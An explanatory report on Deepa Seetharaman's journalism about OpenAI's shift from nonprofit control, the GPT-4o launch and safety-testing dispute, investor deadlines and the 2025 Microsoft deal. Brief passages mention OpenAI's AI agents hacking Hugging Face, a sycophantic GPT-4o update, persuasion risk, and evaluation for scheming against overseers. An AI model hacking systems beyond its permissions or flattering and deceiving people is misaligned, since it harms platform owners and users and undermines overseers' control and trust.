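# Deepa Seetharaman's reporting on OpenAI's for-profit restructuring and nonprofit governance

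## What did OpenAI want to change, and which stories did Seetharaman write?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a charity. In September 2024 reporters learned that its leaders planned to end that control and make the business more like an ordinary company. This restructuring lasted until October 2025 and involved investors, a hostile co-founder and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It left the charity in control of a for-profit company with ordinary shares. Deepa Seetharaman, a technology reporter, covered the beginning for The Wall Street Journal and the end for Reuters, both times with colleagues. Other reporters, including some at Reuters, Bloomberg and Fortune, broke much of the news.

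### A charity with a company beneath it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with the mission of building safe AI that would benefit humanity. A nonprofit has no owners or shareholders. *Profit or Purpose?*, a podcast from the Chicago Booth business school, explains that donors paid for the research and a board of directors had to ensure that the lab's assets and work served the public. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations would never cover the research it planned, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary, the capped-profit company, and Microsoft invested in it.

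Investors in the subsidiary could earn a return of up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For the earliest investors the multiple was 100, so someone who had put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. If the profits due on that stake came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $3 billion, and the nonprofit would have only what its own shares earned. The cap makes no difference to investors whose returns stay below it, but it matters a great deal if OpenAI ever earns the profits that people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most valuable work.

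The nonprofit's board also had full control of the subsidiary, however much outsiders had invested in it. In November 2023 the board used that control to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024), by Krystal Hu and Kenrick Cai, attributes the dismissal to a breakdown in communication and a loss of trust. Employees and investors overwhelmingly backed Altman, and he returned to the job after five days.

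Investors had learned that directors with no duty to maximise their returns could remove Altman, whom they were backing. In *Microsoft, OpenAI reach deal removing fundraising constraints for ChatGPT maker*, Seetharaman, Nellis and Sophia (2025) trace the restructuring talks to the aftermath of this episode, which in their account showed how little power the structure gave to investors and to partners such as Microsoft. Axios reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had begun weighing changes to its governance soon after Altman's return. By the autumn of 2024 the nonprofit had a different board, with more technology executives and with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair. The nine-member board had to approve any change of structure.

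### The plan of September 2024

On September 13, 2024, Fortune published *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* (Hays, 2024), which reported that Altman expected the change the following year. More than one newsroom reported the details on September 25.

Hu and Cai, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI was working on a plan to turn its core business into a for-profit benefit corporation that its nonprofit board would no longer control. The nonprofit would continue to exist and would own a minority stake. Altman would receive equity for the first time, in a company that might be worth $150 billion, and the plan would remove the cap on investors' returns. Reuters described its report as the first to give these details, and Semafor's *OpenAI to restructure as for-profit, giving Sam Altman equity stake* (2024) had summarised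 it by 6 p.m. New York time that day.

The same day, Seetharaman, Jin and Dotan (2024) reported in the Journal's *OpenAI to Become For-Profit Company* that both the nonprofit and Altman would own stakes in the new company. OpenAI was trying to close a funding round of up to $6.5 billion, whose investors, unlike earlier ones, would have no cap on their profits. The three reporters linked the plan to the resignation that day of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and to older complaints among staff about the company's priorities. They called the conversion a "seismic shift" and compared it with OpenAI's launch statement, which had promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The technology blog Daring Fireball reprinted this passage in *CTO Mira Murati Abruptly Leaves OpenAI* (2024), where its writer admitted having thought that Altman's return in 2023 had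 settled the question of profit for good.

The two exclusives established that OpenAI intended to restructure, but nothing was settled in September 2024. Hu and Cai wrote that lawyers and shareholders were still working on the plan and that its timing was uncertain. Axios, which credited Reuters, Bloomberg and the Journal with the reports, cited a source who said the board had not adopted a final plan.

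On December 27, 2024, OpenAI's board published a proposal to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would hold shares in it but, Fortune (2024) reported, would no longer control it. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI completed the restructuring on those terms on October 28, 2025, after Delaware's attorney general said she had no objection.

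A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Two of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, were already PBCs. PBCs attract investors because they are normal companies in most respects. OpenAI's board wrote in December 2024 that, for the amount of money it now needed, investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (quoted in Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business*).

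Ann Lipton, a professor of corporate law at Tulane, told reporters that the law requires only that a PBC's board "balance" mission and profit. She sees the label as a declaration to the public that "doesn't actually have any real enforcement power behind it", as The News International quoted her. In practice, she said, whoever holds a controlling stake decides how closely the company sticks to its purpose. If Lipton is right, the choice of a PBC settled little about how well OpenAI's mission would be protected. The PBC that OpenAI proposed in December 2024 and the one it became in October 2025 differ mainly in who controls them.

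The September 25 reporting has held up on that central point. The December proposal confirmed it about three months later. The Delaware Department of Justice officially confirmed it later still in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which states that OpenAI had at first proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business. The first stories described OpenAI's plan at the time, which later changed to leave the nonprofit in control.

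Altman's stake is less clear. He had said he held no equity because a majority of the board had to have no financial interest in the company, so a stake mattered for governance as well as for his wealth. The day after the stories appeared, he told employees that there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake", which did not rule out a smaller one. *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) contrasts his denial with the reports. In October 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said that he would get no equity at all, which Seetharaman and colleagues called a reversal from discussions the year before. The discussions therefore probably did take place but came to nothing.

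Altman does have a financial interest in OpenAI, however. In 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company, he testified that he had no direct stake but held part of a fund that had invested in it. Cai and Seetharaman (2026), in *Elon Musk's court battle against OpenAI enters homestretch*, also reported testimony that he held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that did business with OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said his own OpenAI stake was worth nearly $30 billion.

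### Seetharaman and her stories

Seetharaman began her career at Reuters, where she wrote about the car industry, labor unions and e-commerce. She moved to the Journal in 2015, became its lead reporter on Facebook, and later covered artificial intelligence from the paper's San Francisco bureau. Her awards include a George Polk Award for business reporting and a Gerald Loeb Award for beat reporting. On April 30, 2025, Roush (2025) reported in *WSJ tech reporter Seetharaman departing* that she was leaving the Journal after a decade. OpenAI announced the reversal five days later, at about the time she was changing employers. She is now a technology correspondent at Reuters, where, according to the National Press Foundation, she focuses on AI, particularly OpenAI.

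While still at the Journal, Seetharaman told PEN America, the writers' organisation, that technology companies are "personality-driven" and that she tries to connect executives' beliefs, alliances and quarrels to the products people use. OpenAI suits that approach because Sam Altman's firing set off the restructuring.

Seetharaman said she checks what one person tells her with a second and then a third. Many of the people she approaches have never spoken to a journalist and know the press mainly from company training that warns them not to leak. Stories reported this way rely on anonymous sources, as both newsrooms' September 2024 exclusives did for much of their detail. Readers have to trust the cross-checking until documents or announcements confirm the reporting, as they did in this case.

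The Journal's owner, News Corp, has a licensing deal that lets OpenAI use articles from the Journal and other News Corp titles in its products. The companies announced the deal in May 2024, four months before the restructuring story, so News Corp had a commercial relationship with OpenAI while Seetharaman was covering it. A paper trying to please a partner would be unlikely to print the September story's passages about departing executives and unhappy staff, but readers should still know of the deal.

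Her name appears on at least four stories about the restructuring or about the lawsuit over it:

- September 25, 2024, The Wall Street Journal: *OpenAI to Become For-Profit Company*, with Berber Jin and Tom Dotan.
- October 28, 2025, Reuters: *Microsoft, OpenAI reach deal removing fundraising constraints for ChatGPT maker*, with Stephen Nellis and Deborah Mary Sophia, on the completed restructuring and the new contract with Microsoft.
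- Spring 2026, Reuters: a report from the first week of the Musk trial by Seetharaman, Bensinger and Cai, who were in the courtroom in Oakland, California.
- May 14, 2026, Reuters: *Elon Musk's court battle against OpenAI enters homestretch*, on the trial's last stretch, with Kenrick Cai and others.

The trial reports belong on the list because Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI could put profit first. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued in August 2024. He accused the company of breaking an agreement to operate as a nonprofit and asked a federal court to block the conversion. OpenAI responded with old messages that it argued showed Musk had supported for-profit status before he failed to win control.

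Seetharaman is listed first in the byline of the October 2025 story, but the note at its end credits the reporting to Sophia and Nellis, with additional reporting by Krystal Hu, and does not mention her. It is therefore safer to attribute the story's facts to the team than to her alone.

Since then she has widened her coverage from how OpenAI is organised to how it behaves, including in two 2026 stories that are not about the restructuring. In June she and Echo Wang wrote Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), about a rivalry that they think may have hastened the boom in generative AI. Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026), written with Raphael Satter and Jeff Horwitz that September, covered OpenAI's struggle to establish what its own AI agents had done after they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

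Two more Journal stories from the last days of September 2024 are harder to attribute. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) summarizes one of them and names the newspaper but no reporter. UCLA Law's *OpenAI's Complex Path to Becoming a For-Profit Company* is a copy of the other, also without a byline, and opens by saying that a conversion meant to simplify OpenAI would itself be enormously complex. Seetharaman discussed the conversion on The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *The Big Changes Tearing OpenAI Apart*, and the episode's notes recommend both stories without bylines. Her appearance is weak evidence that she wrote either story, and "Complex Path" is best credited to the Journal alone until a byline turns up.

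## What did her 2024 reporting say the change meant for safety?

One of the two stories without a byline is Seetharaman's. The Lowdown, a management consultant's blog, reposted the September 27 article as *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI* (Seetharaman, 2024) and named her as the reporter. The Journal's own headline was *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. The repost is not licensed, but its text agrees with Slashdot's summary wherever the two overlap. The blogger wrote the opening lines, which accuse Altman and the investors of caring mainly about money.

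Seetharaman reported that more than 20 researchers and executives had left OpenAI that year. Current and former employees told her the company had rushed product announcements and safety testing. Her main example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024. People familiar with the project said an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. OpenAI replied that the analysis was flawed.

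### Who left, and why

OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023, when the board fired Altman, to 1,700 by the time of the article. It also hired its first chief financial and chief product officers. Seetharaman found the staff divided over these changes. Some, including scientists who had been there for years, believed that the prospect of massive profits had corrupted the culture. Others argued that OpenAI needed products to pay for models that cost billions of dollars, and that AI had to leave the lab to change people's lives.

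The story's most detailed episode is about Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, who had told Altman of his firing and then publicly apologized. Sutskever never returned to the office and resigned in May. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, quit soon after, and executives worried that more people would follow. Murati and Brockman told Sutskever that OpenAI was in disarray and might collapse without him, and they took letters from employees to his home. Altman visited too. Sutskever was seriously considering a return when Brockman called to withdraw the offer, because executives could not work out what his role would be. The executives had feared losing a scientist whom colleagues greatly respected, but Seetharaman did not tie that fear to any particular danger from OpenAI's models.

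Seetharaman's article gives some of the reasons people gave for leaving OpenAI, and *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), a Fortune investigation published four days later, includes others. The Washington Post had reported on the same tensions in July 2024, in a story the Sun Journal reprinted.

| Who left in 2024 | Month | Reasons on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
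| William Saunders, research engineer | February | Saw "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates | The Post, in the Sun Journal |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | May | No public explanation | Seetharaman |
| Jan Leike, safety team co-leader | May | Long disagreement with leaders over priorities; safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" | Seetharaman |
| Gretchen Krueger, policy researcher | May | Wrote in September that nonprofit governance and the profit cap were part of why she had joined | Kahn and colleagues |
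| John Schulman, co-founder | August | Told colleagues he was frustrated by infighting and worried about the mission | Seetharaman |
| Mira Murati, chief technology officer | September | Felt it was the right time to step away, according to a spokesperson | Kahn and colleagues |

Five of these six had left before the restructuring plan became public in mid-September. At an event in Turin the day after Murati's announcement, Altman denied that the departures were related to the plan. The timing supports his denial as far as the plan itself is concerned, but it doesn't address Leike's and Saunders's objections to how OpenAI was already treating safety.

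The concentration of departures among safety staff is more significant than the total of twenty, which would not be remarkable on its own for a company of that size. In May, Fortune (2024) was already questioning whether the safety team was being depleted, and named Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking. A week later, Fortune (2024) mentioned news that OpenAI had failed to give Leike and Sutskever's team the computing power it had promised them. By October, Kahn and colleagues put the loss at nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers in six months.

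Some of the exits may have less worrying explanations. The technology writer M.G. Siegler suggested burnout and lingering fallout from Altman's firing. One commenter on Slashdot called the resignations "basic economics" because nonprofit status had been one of the job's benefits for employees who cared about it, and people leave when a job's benefits shrink. A resignation over the restructuring therefore need not be a judgment that the models are unsafe. But the employees who most valued nonprofit status were probably also the most likely to press for caution, so their leaving could still weaken safety work.

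### The GPT-4o claim

Seetharaman's account of the launch goes as follows:

1. Executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference and draw attention away from their larger rival.
2. They asked researchers for more comprehensive safety testing than originally planned, and gave them nine days to do it.
3. The safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. Their first results, from incomplete data, indicated that the model was safe enough to release.
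4. After the launch, a further analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded the company's standards for persuasion, which she defined as the ability to create content that changes people's beliefs and gets them to do dangerous or illegal things.
5. The team told senior executives and worked on a fix. Some employees complained that with more time they could have dealt with the problem before it reached users.

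The Post had reported the rush two months earlier, citing three unnamed people. It said testers compressed the evaluations into a single week and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach.

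The same person described precautions that do not appear in Seetharaman's story. In April the team agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests for a few weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities. These precautions make the launch look less reckless than it does from the nine-day figure alone. But the fallback could help only if a problem was discovered before launch day, and by Seetharaman's account this one was discovered afterwards.

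Seetharaman added the post-launch finding, the Google deadline and the incomplete data to what the Post had published. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google's conference began. Kahn and colleagues then confirmed parts of her timeline with multiple sources of their own. One of their sources said that safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time and that she had told them the date could not change. OpenAI denied that a rival's calendar had affected the launch date and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

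Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* summarized the Journal's reporting less carefully, saying that OpenAI had released the model despite concerns that it was too risky to deploy safely. Seetharaman made the narrower claim that early results had supported a release and the worrying result came later.

### Did GPT-4o break OpenAI's own rule?

That depends on which standard the model exceeded. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at the time rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories, including persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards. A rise from low to medium therefore had no effect on a launch, but a rise from medium to high should have stopped it.

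OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a published safety assessment, reports that the model's text persuasion "marginally crossed into medium risk" and rates it low risk in cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. A model's overall rating is its highest in any category, so GPT-4o was rated medium risk overall because of persuasion alone.

OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's text by having people read its articles or talk to a chatbot about political topics, then comparing the change in their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive than the human writers overall, but it was in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI tested the voice version by surveying more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. Clips of the AI speaking shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of a human, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much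 as conversations with a person. The effects had almost vanished a week later, and OpenAI rated voice as low risk.

OpenAI's reply to Seetharaman suggests her sources meant that GPT-4o had crossed the line into high risk, not just medium. Its spokeswoman said that a flaw in the methodology had wrongly raised the risk indicators and that the company remained confident in its medium rating. That would be an odd defense if the disputed results had come out at medium. A source also told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher had warned others internally that GPT-4o might be a "high" risk. If Seetharaman's sources meant only that the model had reached medium, her story and the card agree and OpenAI broke no rule.

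OpenAI thus confirmed that a later analysis had produced higher ratings, and disputed only whether they were right. The public evidence doesn't settle this. The card's section on persuasion contains no higher result and no description of a faulty test. OpenAI dated the card August 8, almost three months after the launch, so it cannot show what staff knew on May 13. In the company's favor, it had set its thresholds in advance, which made them harder to change to suit the result. But it could still have redone the measurement, and without both sets of data an outsider cannot tell whether it was correcting a real error or looking for a more convenient result.

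The card's other dates don't prove that OpenAI skipped a step. Outside testers kept working on the model until late June, but much of their work concerned speech, which OpenAI had held back from the May release. Two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, examined GPT-4o after the text version came out, but their results don't bear on persuasion. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to act autonomously, and Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning deceiving its overseers in pursuit of a goal.

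OpenAI also told Axios that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people usually don't report it when a chatbot talks them into a false belief. But neither the Journal nor Fortune identified anyone harmed by the model's persuasiveness. The comparison supports Seetharaman's reporting that OpenAI rushed and that the later finding existed. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI's own policy should have stopped the model's release.

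### Was the restructuring to blame?

Seetharaman linked OpenAI's structure to safety most directly on the Journal's podcast on October 1, 2024. She argued that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, was supposed to be free of the pressure to make money, and that the new structure would bring that pressure back. She said the effects would extend beyond OpenAI because other AI developers copy its norms. She also shared the response she had heard from insiders, that OpenAI was doing more on products but not less on safety.

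The GPT-4o launch fits both her argument and the insiders' answer, because OpenAI asked for more testing than it had first planned but left too little time for it. A company can expand its safety effort and still give each test less care if its launches speed up faster than its testing does. The loss of so many safety researchers is harder to reconcile with the insiders' view.

The first step of her argument is weak, because nonprofit control had not kept commercial pressure away. The capped-profit company had taken outside money since 2019, and by September 2024 its revenue was running at about $4 billion a year. In a passage from the Journal's September 25 story that Daring Fireball reprinted, Seetharaman and her colleagues dated the shift in priorities to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which employees began to complain that shipping products was coming before safe AI. They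 also mention staff leaving to start Anthropic, but that happened in 2021. The dispute over priorities therefore began earlier than the Journal's chronology implies, and long before the restructuring.

OpenAI released GPT-4o four months before the plan became public, when a nonprofit controlled the company. If the sources are right about Google, the immediate cause of the rush was competition, which OpenAI would have faced under any legal form. Even as a charity, it would also have needed revenue to cover its computing bills. Another Slashdot commenter pointed out that money for equipment and power has to come from customers because investors will not provide it forever. But by removing the profit cap, the restructuring would change how hard investors might push for very large profits.

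The launch of o1, a model built for multi-step reasoning, is closer to a case of the restructuring affecting safety. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman insisted on a quick release in September 2024 largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. OpenAI was courting those investors for the same funding round that depended on the conversion. Many of Murati's teams thought o1 was not ready, and the group responsible for making its answers safer and more helpful was still refining it after the launch. The need to please investors seems to have overridden caution, though the account of Altman's motive comes from one unnamed person. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said the release had shown rigorous evaluation. OpenAI later rated o1 medium for persuasion, about as persuasive as human writers but not better than the best of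 them.

While the nonprofit was still in charge, OpenAI substantially cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. That month OpenAI also released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree, without having a test for the problem. It later described its reviews as a mix of standard tests and informal staff trials known as "vibe checks". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion before release, so the kind of result at issue in the GPT-4o dispute could no longer delay a launch.

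Nonprofit control may still have had value, because the board could dismiss a chief executive, as it had in 2023, and that power might matter most in an emergency that has not happened yet. But in the Journal, Post and Fortune accounts of these launches, the board never delays one. Seetharaman reported that Murati repeatedly delayed products, including search and voice features, because she thought they were not ready. Murati's authority to do so came from her job as an executive under Altman, and the nonprofit's control of the company did nothing to protect it.

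## How did she report the money, from the investors' deadline to the Microsoft deal?

OpenAI's investors set a deadline for the restructuring when the company raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation in October 2024. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times, from documents the paper had reviewed, that OpenAI had two years to become a for-profit business or the funding would turn into debt. Seetharaman instead described the penalty as allowing dissatisfied investors to ask for their money back.

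The two accounts mostly agree once the form of the investment is clear. In mid-September, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure* (2024) had reported that the round would probably consist of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when an agreed event happens. The valuation depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap on investors' profits. If OpenAI did not make these changes, it would owe the investors their money. However, Seetharaman's wording suggests that each investor would have a choice, whereas Metz's suggests that a missed deadline would create the debt automatically.

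Repayment would have been painful for OpenAI, which expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. But investors also had reasons not to insist on it. A shareholder who put in $100 million at the October 2024 valuation would have had about $318 million a year later, when OpenAI was worth $500 billion (ignoring dilution from later rounds), while a lender would have had $100 million plus interest. If OpenAI had been growing fast and close to finishing the restructuring in October 2026, its investors would probably have given it more time.

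SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, then brought the deadline forward. Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025) reported in March that SoftBank could cut OpenAI's new funding round if the company had not restructured by December 31. Reuters credited the Journal with breaking the news but named no reporter, so nothing connects that story to Seetharaman.

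News outlets disagreed about the size of the cut. Reuters wrote that the whole round could fall from $40 billion to $20 billion. CNBC reported, in a story carried by NBC Philadelphia, *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion*, that the round would fall to $30 billion and SoftBank's own part from $30 billion to $20 billion. CNBC's version fits the later figures better. Reuters reported in *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts* that SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion of its commitment to other investors. SoftBank's own payments came to $30 billion.

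SoftBank made the last of those payments, $22.5 billion, on December 26, 2025, and then owned about 11% of OpenAI, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. It paid in full even though OpenAI had announced more than seven months earlier that the nonprofit would stay in control. SoftBank seems to have been willing to accept nonprofit control as long as it got ordinary shares. This weakens the argument that OpenAI had to end nonprofit control to raise the money, although SoftBank might have preferred the original plan.

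### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent

OpenAI could not meet either deadline without Microsoft, its largest backer, which held a capped claim on profits rather than ordinary shares. The two companies had to agree on how many shares in the new company Microsoft would get for that claim. Microsoft also had a 2019 contract that gave it a say in where OpenAI could buy computing power and sell its products.

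TipRanks credited Berber Jin and Corrie Driebusch of the Journal with reporting in October 2024 on the dispute over Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. OpenAI had hired Goldman Sachs as its adviser, and Microsoft had hired Morgan Stanley. Confino (2024), in *Microsoft and OpenAI are haggling over the tech giant's stake*, summarized their story and added that Microsoft would probably want governance rights too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not expected OpenAI's board to fire Altman in November 2023, and told CNBC that week that "something has to change around the governance".

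Reuters' *OpenAI aims to attract more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was discussing whether to drop a clause in its contract with Microsoft, in the hope of attracting further investment. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's most advanced technology once OpenAI created AGI, which the contract defined as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft could therefore lose access just when the technology became most valuable. But the clause also limited how far a commercial partner could profit from AGI, so removing it would weaken one of the protections OpenAI had built into its early deals.

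The companies also disagreed about cloud computing and revenue. Microsoft had exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's software tools through Azure, its cloud platform, and OpenAI paid it a share of revenue. On September 11, 2025, they announced a non-binding agreement on new terms without disclosing them. Hu and Nellis (2025) reported the announcement for Reuters in *Microsoft Reaches Deal for Restructuring of OpenAI*. Seetharaman's byline was on the story about the final deal seven weeks later.

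### The Reuters story of October 28, 2025

Seetharaman and colleagues reported that the deal "frees the ChatGPT maker to move away from its nonprofit roots" and probably go public. They explained in the next sentence that a nonprofit would control the new company. Most of the story is about why OpenAI needed the freedom. Its contract with Microsoft had restricted how it could raise money and buy computing power, and the demands of ChatGPT's users made those limits a source of tension. Altman said OpenAI had obligations of $1.4 trillion for about 30 gigawatts of data centers over the next few years, an amount nearly three times the company's value.

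OpenAI (2025) published a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, described the Foundation's stake. The Reuters figures match both.

| Term | Reuters story | OpenAI's and Microsoft's announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | 27%, about $135 billion | Roughly 27%, about $135 billion; 32.5% without the recent funding rounds |
| Foundation's stake | 26%, plus a warrant (a right to get more shares later) if OpenAI hits certain milestones | About $130 billion, plus more shares at a valuation milestone |
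| Cloud computing | OpenAI buys $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | The same |
| Microsoft's rights to the technology | Some rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI | Models and products through 2032, with "appropriate safety guardrails" after AGI; research methods until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever comes first |
| Declaring AGI | An independent panel must verify OpenAI's claim | The same |
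| Revenue share | About 20%, according to unnamed sources, until the panel declares AGI; payments can come later | No percentage; lasts until the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period |

Microsoft had invested $13.8 billion. Its $135 billion stake was worth 9.8 times that, the "nearly 10 times" in the story. The gain of about $121 billion was on paper, since Microsoft had not sold the shares and their value came from private funding rounds. The multiple leaves out the revenue share Microsoft had already received.

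The reporters were less precise about AGI. They described it as the point at which AI can match a well-educated adult. The definition Reuters had published ten months earlier, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is harder to meet. A reader could therefore think the panel might end the revenue share sooner than the contract allowed. The reporters also omitted the safety guardrails on Microsoft's use of models built after AGI. The companies gave no details of those guardrails, but the announcement of the Microsoft deal didn't mention safety anywhere else.

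A larger omission is that the story reports the Foundation's 26% stake but not the claim on profits above the cap that the nonprofit gave up for it. With OpenAI valued at $500 billion, the stake made the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world. If OpenAI kept growing, the old claim might have been worth much more, depending on the caps, which varied by investor, and on how much investors had already been paid. The warrant would recover some of the difference.

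Seetharaman's share of this work is unclear. Reuters first published a shorter version, *Microsoft, OpenAI reach new deal valuing OpenAI at $500 billion* (Nellis and Sophia, 2025), which included the 27% stake, the return, the Azure contract and the panel. The version with Seetharaman's name added the Foundation's percentage, the revenue share, Altman's livestream, the old tensions with Microsoft, and nearly everything about Altman's pay and power. The emphasis on a chief executive's power fits her view that personalities drive technology companies. However, the later version also added Krystal Hu to the credits, so some or all of the new material may be Hu's.

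### Altman gets power but no shares

Some reports in September 2024 put Altman's planned stake as high as 7%, which would have been worth $10.5 billion at a $150 billion valuation. Fortune (2024) reported that at the staff meeting where Altman denied any plan for a "giant equity stake", he and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said investors were concerned that he had no equity. Taylor confirmed that the board had discussed whether giving Altman equity would benefit the company and its mission.

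Investors usually want a chief executive to own shares so that he gains and loses along with them. That incentive is awkward for a charity whose mission is safety, because a chief executive with $10 billion in shares would lose money from any delay that lowered their price. By October 2025 OpenAI had dropped the idea of giving Altman a stake, and its spokesperson told Reuters that his pay of about $76,000 a year would not change either. The story doesn't include the board's reason.

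Altman still had neither equity nor a raise in February 2026, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The stock paid to roughly 4,000 employees may matter more for governance than a stake for Altman would have. Employees helped force the board to take him back in 2023, and directors who wanted to dismiss him now would face a staff with far more money tied to the share price.

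Seetharaman and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the new company would function more like a traditional one, "cementing Altman's power". They didn't attribute this judgment to anyone, and their evidence supports only part of it. Altman did gain more freedom to make deals, because OpenAI could now buy computing power without first offering the business to Microsoft, and could sell ordinary shares to raise money. He also sat on the Foundation's board, which appoints and removes the directors of the business. But he had only one vote there and no shares to vote in the company, and the nonprofit kept the control that its directors had used to fire him.

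### Where safety and the regulators went

The Reuters story mentions safety twice. The reporters noted that OpenAI began as a "nonprofit AI safety group", and they quoted Adam Sarhan, chief executive of the investment firm 50 Park Investments, who said OpenAI still faced scrutiny over "transparency, data usage, and safety oversight". Sarhan added that the new structure should bring more innovation and accountability. The story quotes no safety researchers or critics of the restructuring, and it does not mention the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose consent OpenAI needed.

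Other outlets covered the regulators in more depth that day. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) opened with the news that OpenAI had completed its conversion after the two attorneys general said they would not oppose it. The Delaware Department of Justice presented the outcome as "structural reform and action on safety". Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* was mostly about what each company gained, but it also warned that the nonprofit would have fewer guardrails for holding the business to its mission. It quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, who said the nonprofit served "at the beck and call" of the for-profit.

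The short version of the Reuters story doesn't mention the attorneys general either, in ThePrint's copy or any other, so nobody cut them when the story grew. Reuters may have covered them in another story, since news agencies commonly divide a large announcement among several, and one about Microsoft, written for readers watching its shares, would naturally concentrate on the contract. The omission is still a weakness of this story, because someone who read only this one would know that a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, but not that two states had obtained commitments about how it would use that control.

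The emphasis on capital was reasonable, because SoftBank's money and OpenAI's plans for data centers both depended on the restructuring. But the October story describes OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in obligations only as a reason to raise funds. Obligations that large also give the company strong reasons to keep releasing products, which raises a question about safety. Seetharaman had raised that question with listeners a year earlier, when she argued that the new structure would restore the pressure to make money.

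### What happened to the deal, and to the public offering

The AGI terms did not last long. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft kept its license to models and products through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In a history of the AGI clause on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison concluded from that phrase that the clause was dead. Willison (2026) also quotes a joint statement from two months earlier in which the companies had left the clause unchanged. If Willison is right, OpenAI can no longer save money by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft has less reason to dispute such a declaration. But AGI would also no longer reduce Microsoft's rights to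 the technology, as it would have under the 2019 contract.

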